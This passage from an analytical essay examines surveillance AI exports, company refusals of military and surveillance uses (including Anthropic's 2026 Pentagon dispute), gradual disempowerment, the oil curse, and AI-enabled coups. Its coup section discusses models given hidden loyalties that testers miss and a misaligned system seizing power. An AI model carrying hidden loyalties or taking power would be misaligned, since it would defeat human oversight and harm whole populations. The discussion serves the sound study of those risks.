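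Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, by 7 to 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in unrest. The researchers found no such pattern for strong democracies, for surveillance AI from the United States or for other advanced technologies, but they did find a similar one for arms imports from China. The 7-point estimate is only borderline statistically significant, and because the data are yearly, it is unclear whether the unrest or the purchases came first. Still, purchases were no higher two years before the unrest than one year before it, so governments do not seem to have stocked up in advance.

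Countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest tended to hold less fair and open elections afterwards. Beraja and colleagues think both may result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not claim that the technology caused the change in elections. One of 21 countries with above-median purchases during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 with lower purchases. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 11 percent of the time.

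The decline in elections was about as large when the imports came from the United States, although that estimate is less certain. A ban on Chinese exports alone might therefore affect which company supplies a government more than whether the government gets the technology.

States have more influence over the trade in surveillance tools than over research or the collection of commercial data. Foreign governments are often the customers. Police contracts inside China helped create the suppliers, and companies became more likely to export after winning these contracts. Beraja and colleagues could not test whether the Chinese government also subsidises sales to autocracies. Commercial reasons matter too. Countries with no AI investment of their own imported more from China, and a poor city that wants cameras to manage traffic may choose the cheapest supplier.

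### Buyers who changed their minds

In *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Quintin (2026) argues that as long as the surveillance industry exists, it will be "an irresistible tool for anti-democratic forces". That may be true of would-be autocrats, but many American towns have resisted using such tools.

Flock Safety sells cameras that record the licence plates of passing cars, and police can search the records. From 2021 to late August 2026, 214 cities and counties dropped Flock, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The count comes from Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance. Its *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspended contracts and ones that a city did not renew, and generally dates them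 by the vote or announcement. Flock said in 2025 that it served more than 5,000 communities, so about 4 percent have left.

*Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some cameras kept recording after local governments cancelled their contracts, and that police departments unplugged or removed cameras when Flock ignored requests to take them down. A city can also buy plate readers from one of Flock's competitors. Even so, 90 local governments acted in a single month, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that police always want more surveillance and always get it. It probably helped that residents can see a camera on their street, whereas few people ever learn that an agency has bought their address from a data broker.

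Legal limits have had mixed results. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and the European Union has since prohibited certain uses of AI for surveillance. But New Orleans and Virginia loosened their restrictions on facial recognition as police continued to want it. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020, then allowed police to use it for violent crimes less than two years later, when crime was rising. Virginia replaced a near-ban on local police use with a law that permitted it under certain conditions.

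Some buyers stopped using systems that did not work well. Chicago's police used software to list people they thought likely to be involved in shootings. In 2016 researchers at the RAND Corporation found that people on an early version of the list were no more likely than similar people to become victims, but were more likely to be arrested. The police dropped the list in 2019. In 2020 Los Angeles dropped a program that predicted where crimes would happen, citing its budget, after the police department's inspector general could not establish that the program reduced crime.

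Demand for prediction continued after these failures. ICE signed its first contract for monitoring a million people a few months after Los Angeles dropped its program, and under its 2026 contract it again aims to identify crimes before anyone commits them. The newer system will have far more data, but that will not help much if the behaviour is hard to predict.

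## What happens when a company refuses a surveillance or military use

When a company refuses a surveillance or military use of its technology, the customer may switch to a supplier that accepts it. This is called substitution, and a common objection is that it makes refusal futile. In the best-known refusals since 2018, most of the customers found another supplier or already had one, but some replacements took much longer than others.

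### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose five companies could supply a system, and each refuses with probability 0.7, whatever the others do. The chance that all five refuse is:

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

The customer finds a supplier about 83 percent of the time, even though each company would probably rather not sell. A company that refuses prevents the sale only if the other four refuse too, which happens 24 percent of the time.

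Different assumptions change the answer a lot:

| Assumption | Chance that all refuse | Chance that the rest refuse if the first does |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies decide independently | 17% | 24% |
| Two companies decide independently | 49% | 70% |
| Five companies, which half the time all make the same choice | 43% | 62% |
| Five companies; once the first refuses, each of the others refuses with probability 0.5 | 4% | 6% |

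Companies might make the same choice because their employees share a profession and talk to each other, or because a scandal embarrasses the whole industry. But one company's refusal can make the others more eager to sell, since it leaves them a larger share of the market.

If only two of the five companies make a good enough product, the effect is almost the same as having only two suppliers. Switching costs can also keep an agency from replacing a company that refuses. Suppose a forbidden use is worth $30 million a year to an agency, the replacement's lower quality costs it $10 million a year, and moving its systems costs $50 million. The agency recovers the cost of moving in two and a half years, so it will probably switch if it expects to need the system for longer than that. If the lower quality instead costs $30 million a year, the agency does better to accept the original supplier's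 limits.

### Google, the facial recognition pauses and Microsoft

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with software. Google won a contract to identify and classify objects in the images. Several thousand employees signed a letter against the work, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, which was due to end in 2019. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* uses the project as an example of tension between a technology company's staff and its management.

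Palantir had taken over much of the work by the end of 2019, and other companies also contributed. Because Google kept working until its contract ended, there was little or no gap. The cost of the change to the Pentagon isn't public. Palantir's 2024 contract for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, was worth up to $480 million, far more than Google's original contract, but the system had also become much larger, so the difference is weak evidence of what Google's refusal cost. Google's ban on AI for weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years.

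In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general-purpose facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely.

Few police departments needed a replacement, because specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already supplied most of the market. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's few known police customers, did stop using the software. Overall, the pauses had little effect on the police. Amazon can give up police customers without losing much revenue, and its pause left the market to companies such as Clearview AI that would lose most of their business by refusing.

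In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some of the cloud and AI services that the unit used, while keeping other contracts with the Israeli military. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit had moved the data within days of the first report, before Microsoft disabled the services, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither the cost of the move nor Amazon's role has been publicly confirmed. The unit could move the data so quickly because storage is easy to replace.

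### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic seemed to be in a much stronger position in early 2026. Claude was the primary AI on the Pentagon's classified networks and was deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Claude should therefore have been hard to replace.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a federal appeals court's account of how the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

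The government did more than end the contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the government's record of reasons for them "slim". According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, the government had never applied that designation to an American company.

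Within hours, Hegseth and Sam Altman announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI to take Anthropic's place. Altman said the Pentagon had guaranteed that it would not use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons either. Observers doubted that these guarantees were as strong as Anthropic's, since Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points. Altman later called the hasty contract a mistake, and the two sides renegotiated some of its restrictions.

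Moving the Pentagon's systems took much longer than signing a contract. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that 25 "power users" began testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI that month. By 1 May the Pentagon had signed agreements for classified work with seven companies, including those three, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026).

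At the end of June, one of Anthropic's lawsuits led to the release of emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. According to Constantin's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei consistently ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". The emails show that the dispute was about who could set limits, because Anthropic was willing to supply Claude for most other military purposes.

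Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

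The final rulings also favored opposite sides. On 27 August Lin found that the government's actions "constituted unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", as quoted in Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement security law.

The Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude by then. On 10 September, eight days after the original deadline, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, Prensa Libre carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

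Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported later that month. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By the start of December 2026, the Pentagon had replaced Claude and Anthropic was still seeking a rehearing, which might lead to the label being removed but not restore the lost business.

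### Who should decide which uses are acceptable

The government's best argument is that voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can stop officials who break the law, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, commanders would have to check an operation against several companies' rules. A company with different politics might forbid uses that most citizens support, such as shooting down incoming missiles automatically. The military also has good reason to worry about relying on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented a national security risk.

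Anthropic's argument is partly technical. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records the company's view that Claude cannot yet safely monitor Americans on a mass scale or run weapons that kill without human control. The maker of a system often knows more about its failures than the customer does, although the maker may be wrong.

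The word "lawful" is also a weak limit where the law lags behind the technology. An agency that buys location records without a warrant and analyses them with a language model could profile millions of people while obeying its own interpretation of the law. The government can fairly reply that Congress should change the law if people dislike the result. But until then, a supplier that thinks the use is wrong has no obvious duty to help.

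The democratic argument shows that the Pentagon may choose a supplier whose terms it prefers, but not that the government may stop other customers from dealing with the company that refused. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's order made this distinction, leaving the Pentagon free to buy from someone else while blocking the wider campaign against the company. That distinction seems right. The two courts disagreed on the harder question of whether the supply-chain designation was an honest judgement about risk or a punishment.

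Punishing a company that refuses could make it easier to replace, because other companies would have more to lose by refusing too. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, but the company argued that the designation could cost it billions in revenue. If the threat of similar treatment lowered each company's chance of refusing from 70 to 40 percent, the chance that all five would refuse would fall from 17 to 1 percent. The threat might also persuade some companies not to sell to the Pentagon at all, leaving it with fewer suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

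### What the military asked for

The news site The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting".

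All four companies, including Anthropic, had therefore accepted military work. Anthropic refused only two uses and wanted to continue the relationship. Its objection was much narrower than that of the Google employees who opposed Project Maven.

The Pentagon also asked the companies to forecast the risks of future AI models. The contracts describe leading AI companies as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this claim was dubious and had dangerous implications. If Khlaaf is right, the Pentagon was relying on its suppliers for warnings they may not be able to give.

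One document calls for OpenAI to supply a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it declines as few military requests as possible. There is an innocent reason to want this, since an ordinary chatbot might decline to summarise a report on explosives for a bomb disposal team. But it also removes a safeguard. A contract can forbid a use, but the supplier may be unable to see what happens on a classified network, whereas a model can refuse a request as soon as someone makes it.

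Whether OpenAI accepted the clause is disputed. Biddle (2026) found it in an updated contract numbered P00003, as reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of the contract, with the same number, on 6 February 2026. OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that the released text was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

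OpenAI's explanation still supports the claim that the Pentagon proposed the wording. If the February date is right, the Pentagon did so more than two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, so the demand for compliant models wasn't just a reaction to Anthropic's refusal. If OpenAI did reject the clause, then a supplier can sometimes refuse a term without losing the contract.

### Delay, price and terms

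| Refusal | Replacement | Time needed | Public evidence of the buyer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | Palantir and others | By late 2019, with little or no gap | None that isolates the refusal |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, police facial recognition (2020) | Mostly specialists already in the market | Usually none | Probably small |
| Microsoft, Israeli military unit (2025) | Reportedly Amazon | Days to move the data | None |
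| Anthropic, two military uses (2026) | OpenAI, Google and xAI | Hours to agree with OpenAI, about seven months to finish | Testing and migration, with no published total |

The delays depended mainly on how hard the product was to replace. Moving stored recordings took days, but moving classified work off Claude took about seven months. Any delay to the uses Anthropic had forbidden was shorter than that, because the Pentagon found new suppliers and could use their models as soon as they were ready. It had moved the Maven work months before September. There is no public evidence that it has used a replacement for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's refusal delayed either use.

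It is even harder to judge how much the military lost by replacing Claude. Michael told reporters that the change had "been great", that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that Grok, xAI's model, was much faster than both. An official defending the decision would be likely to say so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That sounds like a very large loss, but the official mainly blamed the Pentagon's unclassified platform, which lacked AI agents and connections to other software. Those restrictions would slow down any model. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that military AI has been subject to "minimal transparency", which makes it difficult for outsiders to find better evidence than these anecdotes.

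Refusals most clearly affect contract terms. Anthropic's refusal made the limits in OpenAI's contract a public issue, and OpenAI renegotiated them. OpenAI might have asked for some limits anyway, and the new ones leave room for interpretation. Still, a refusal that fails to stop a sale can make it harder for the next supplier to accept the same terms quietly. Microsoft's decision had a similar effect on cloud storage, because any company that stores the Israeli unit's data now knows what the recordings are.

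One company's refusal can also weaken the next company's. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the "number one idea" was now to use several. Some of the seven companies with classified agreements mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so they aren't all equal replacements, but the Pentagon can now switch between at least three leading models much more easily than it could in February. The next company to refuse will therefore have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

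In these cases, substitution looks like a structural pressure. Buyers who still wanted the service could generally get it, even though the cases involved different countries, different executives, and products ranging from storage to advanced AI. The sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because a refusal is more likely to make news when the customer is determined to get the service than when the customer gives up.

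The attempt to punish Anthropic looks more like an incidental factor. Another defence secretary could have let the contract end and bought from OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that officials in the same government did not all agree on how to treat the company. Different people could have spared Anthropic the blacklist, but they would have had much more difficulty keeping Claude's two prohibitions in place while several capable rivals were willing to negotiate.

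## Whether concentrated power could last once AI replaces people

Google's employees had some influence over Project Maven because Google needed them. Rulers need far more people than any company does. Several researchers argue that if AI replaced most of those people, whoever controlled the AI might keep power much longer than past rulers have. This argument is based partly on well-documented history and partly on AI systems that nobody has built.

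### What rulers need people for

Governments have always depended on workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and repressive ones also depend on informants. East Germany's Stasi had more than 170,000 informants in 1989, nearly two for every full-time officer. This dependence gives people bargaining power, since workers can strike, taxpayers can hide income, officials can deliberately lose paperwork and soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

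Over longer periods, the same dependence may have made governments more generous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that states that needed educated workers and motivated conscripts had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Carvalho adds that the advanced economies built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolution.

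Need alone isn't enough, however. Slaveholders needed their slaves' labour and gave them no rights. People gain bargaining power only if they can withhold their cooperation, or if they cooperate better when free. A simple calculation shows how much the second condition could matter to a government:

revenue lost = share of revenue that depends on people's work × fall in their output

Suppose harsh repression makes people 20 percent less productive. A government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from their work loses 16 percent of its income. If AI supplies most of the revenue and people's work supplies only 10 percent, the same repression costs the government 2 percent of its income.

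### How the economy, culture and the state could drift away

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people lose control without any AI system rebelling. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

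The argument begins with the economy. Workers in the United States have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, so companies mostly make what ordinary people want. Competition pushes companies to replace workers with AI, and so do taxes that are lighter on software than on labor. The change can speed up if people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, because employers then have even more reason to automate.

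As wages shrink, companies have less reason to produce for people who live on them. In the milder version, people grow richer but control a falling share of the economy. In the severe version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities become unaffordable.

The next step in the argument concerns culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and users found that models from other companies would imitate it after a few lines of prompting. This is the least developed part of the argument.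 Sydney did little harm, and it spread through stories and prompts that people wrote.

A government that taxes AI profits needs fewer productive citizens, and one with automated police and soldiers has less reason to fear disobedience. If AI also drafts and interprets laws, citizens may struggle to understand them well enough to challenge them.

Using one of these systems to correct another creates a new problem each time. Voters could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income, but people who live on government payments can't threaten to withhold taxes, so the government would gain leverage over them. Asking the government to protect people from manipulative AI content would give it more control over what they read. Giving voters more power over the government would also give more power to anyone who can use AI to sway voters. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation have more money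 to spend on lobbying.

The obvious objection is that people would still have votes, property and legal rights. In rich democracies, most pensioners have left the workforce and none serve in the army, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote and because workers expect to grow old. Someone who owned shares in AI companies could also live well without a wage. Kulveit and colleagues reply, using an example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But that took generations, and the aristocrats kept their legal rights throughout. The example of pensioners shows that votes can protect people who have little economic leverage, as long as elections decide who governs. But pensioners have always lived among workers, soldiers and officials who had such leverage,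 so we can't infer from their example what would happen if hardly anyone did.

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who saw their jobs disappearing would probably organise, strike and vote for parties that promised to restrict AI. AI could help them by, for example, reading every government contract, drafting lawsuits or coordinating thousands of volunteers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests at the speed of automated institutions. That would work only if neither the government nor the AI's developer could switch the delegates off or turn them into informants. A strike is powerful while employers still need the strikers, so resistance has the best chance before AI has replaced most workers.

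### Many companies and nobody in charge

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch's stories about automated companies reach a similar end through trade alone. The companies deal mostly with each other and sell people plenty of very cheap goods. Those low prices are one reason nobody stops them, because American competition law judges companies mainly by their effect on consumers, and consumers seem to be doing well. Countries that strictly regulate the companies fall behind countries that don't. By the time people want to shut the companies down, they depend on them to survive, and governments could stop them only by fighting a civil war. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need and machines do not.

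Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 Critch put the chance of human extinction through this kind of gradual loss of control at 50 percent. The figure does not come from a model or data set, so it is best read as a measure of how worried Critch is.

One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would not destroy the air they breathe. This objection is strong if one company does all the damage. If thousands of companies each do a little, the result is a hazard externality, and the owners would have strong reason to agree on a common rule. But a rule that owners wrote for themselves might do little for people who owned nothing.

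Competition between owners might still spread the gains widely. If several companies sold equally good AI, they would have to undercut each other, and most of the benefit would go to their customers. Legal advice that now costs $300 might cost $3, which would greatly help someone with a small income. This is a good reply to the claim that people would inevitably become poor, if they still have some income to spend. It is a weaker reply to the claim that they would lose influence, because cheap legal advice helps only if the courts still enforce people's rights.

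Carvalho considers competition policy critical because, without it, a few AI companies could gain power like that of unions in a general strike. They could harm a whole country by cutting off its access to their systems. He expects governments to be reluctant to break up such companies, because they would want the growth and see the companies as important to national security.

### What oil wealth has done to democracy

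Some governments already get most of their money without relying on their citizens' work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil, which needs a lot of capital, puts control in a few hands and can support a state that hardly taxes its people, which political scientists call a rentier state. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that taxes raise less than 5 percent of national income in the Gulf countries and about 25 percent in advanced economies. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

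Rentier states differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they feel threatened. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. If Eibl and Hertog are right, the comparison with AI is more worrying, because a ruler with automated security forces might have no rebellion to fear.

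Researchers have long disputed whether oil harms democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined earlier studies and found a negative link overall that varied considerably between regions. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had analysed data going back to 1800 and found no such link. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

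Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Income from AI now goes mainly to companies too. On this evidence, AI wealth would weaken democracy mostly where governments came to depend on it for revenue. The companies might still gain political influence, which the oil research does not measure.

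The best evidence that oil money makes countries less democratic comes from countries whose oil began to run out. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries where production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a 100-point democracy scale had risen by about 9 points relative to the trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests increased, as the theory predicts. Other events at the time of each peak could explain the rise, but the peaks came in different years, and democracy had not been rising faster than the trend before them. Power based on AI may not weaken in this way, because AI does not run out as an oil field does.

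Other researchers doubt that the pattern is general. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that it is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some newer democracies survive. Indonesia and Mexico became democratic while producing a lot of oil. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, examined Guyana, where ExxonMobil found huge oil deposits in 2015 and the government refused for five months to accept that it had lost the 2020 election. They blame ethnic divisions and winner-take-all politics that are much older than the oil, although the case appears to fit the oil curse closely.

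Researchers agree more about the importance of the institutions a country had before it found oil. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found signs of the curse in 100 developing countries when they did not account for earlier institutions that promoted democracy. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This gives today's established democracies some reason for optimism, but Norway's government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, officials and workers. Oil removes one of the ways a government depends on its people, while the AI in these scenarios would remove nearly all of them, and no country has been in that position.

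### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Power could also change hands suddenly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to take over a country. In their summary, they point out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants. AI that could do those jobs would remove the need to persuade people to do them.

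Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each of whom would obey an illegal order with probability 0.9, whatever the others did. The chance that all of them obey is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If 20 copies of one AI model replaced the commanders and all responded the same way, the coup's chance of success would be 90 percent. Copies in different situations might not behave identically, but they would probably agree much more often than 20 people would. This agreement could also make a coup less likely. If the developer had trained the model to refuse illegal orders 99 percent of the time, the chance would be 1 percent. The risk therefore depends heavily on who trains the model and whether anyone else can check it.

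Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. A head of state or company could openly make an AI workforce loyal to one person instead of to the law. A developer could give a model a hidden loyalty that testers might miss, and the army and civil service could then adopt the model. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves. The researchers consider the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

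The first danger could arise without anyone plotting it. The Pentagon proposed a clause about "minimal refusal rates", and a model that rarely refused anything would also be less likely to refuse an illegal order.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the online forum LessWrong argued that plotters would also be taking a great risk. They would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its users did not intend, could take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but perhaps not an overconfident one, and a takeover by the AI would also be bad for everyone else.

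The report's scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems. AI is advancing quickly at work that needs only a computer. Holding a city is much harder to automate because it takes forces that can guard buildings, control crowds and repair their own equipment. No government can yet hold a city without thousands of people.

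### Why dictatorships have ended

A lasting dictatorship must also survive its founder. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession has been the weak point of totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but the Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders replaced them. Gorbachev's reforms eventually ended the Soviet system. Caplan thought that future technology could prevent such changes. Better surveillance could expose doubters before they rose to the top, screening could identify loyal successors, and longer lives could delay succession. He put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5 percent, though he admitted this was a guess.

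Caplan wrote before modern AI, which might provide a successor that never ages and whose goals never change. A dictator could train a system to apply the dictator's own views when advising, monitoring or even replacing later leaders. But someone would still have to maintain the system, and that person could change it.

A regime can last a very long time only if its risk of ending each year is very low. The table uses invented figures for that yearly risk: 1 percent from succession, 0.5 percent from disloyal soldiers and officials, 0.3 percent from popular revolt, and 0.2 percent from foreign defeat or economic collapse.

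| Risks that remain | Total per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2.0% | 13% | Almost zero |
| All except revolt | 1.7% | 18% | Almost zero |
| Succession, and foreign defeat or collapse | 1.2% | 30% | Almost zero |
| Only foreign defeat or collapse | 0.2% | 82% | 14% |

With these figures, watching the public closely achieves little by itself. To last for centuries, a regime must also control disloyal insiders and manage succession, and even then strong foreign rivals could bring it down. Caplan therefore worried most about a world government, which would have no rivals. Assadi lists world government among the conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, so an institution that prevents that future could also help a regime last for centuries.

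Existing technology offers some evidence about shorter periods. "The Digital Dictators" (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, found that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017. Those that survived used significantly more digital repression on average, such as online censorship and surveillance. The comparison doesn't show how much the tools helped, because rich and well-organised regimes can more easily adopt them and would probably last longer anyway. The *AI-tocracy* study comes closer to isolating an effect, but it measured local unrest, not regime survival.

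China's protests of 2022 show how much even a heavily equipped state can depend on cooperation. On 24 November, a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, a city under lockdown, and many Chinese people blamed Covid barriers for trapping the victims. Crowds gathered in several cities over the following days, some holding blank sheets of paper. Less than two weeks after the protests spread, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The protests were probably only one cause, since the virus was already escaping control and the lockdowns were damaging the economy.

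But the policy had needed huge numbers of people to take swabs, guard gates and stay at home, and cameras could not replace them. Workers also had leverage because they could disrupt production in a way that robots would not. In the same week, employees at the world's largest iPhone factory, in Zhengzhou, clashed with guards over pay and living conditions, after weeks of disruption that had already delayed Apple's newest phones.

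Rulers can also make disastrous mistakes because people are afraid to tell them the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. In "Spirals of Delusion" (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make such errors worse, because a system trained on censored or falsified data will repeat what the ruler already believes and make it look objective.

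Satellites and electricity meters would make a false harvest report easier to detect today. They are much less useful for finding out what people think, especially if people know software is reading their messages. Still, a misled ruler can stay in power, as Mao did until he died in 1976.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

| Step in the argument | Evidence today | What it would require |
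|---|---|---|
| Governments with income from other sources answer less to citizens | Measured for oil since about 1980, but disputed outside the Gulf | AI income that goes largely to governments |
| Digital surveillance helps rulers stay in power | Measured as a correlation, with some evidence of an effect on local unrest | Tools that already exist |
| Most people lose their economic leverage | Extrapolated from the automation of particular tasks | AI and robots that are cheaper than people at nearly all work |
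| Culture stops depending on people | Extrapolated from small examples such as Sydney | AI that produces and consumes most ideas |
| A small group seizes power without human help | None | Machines that can replace soldiers and police on the ground |
| One regime lasts for centuries | None | Reliable AI officials, soldiers and successors, and no strong rivals |

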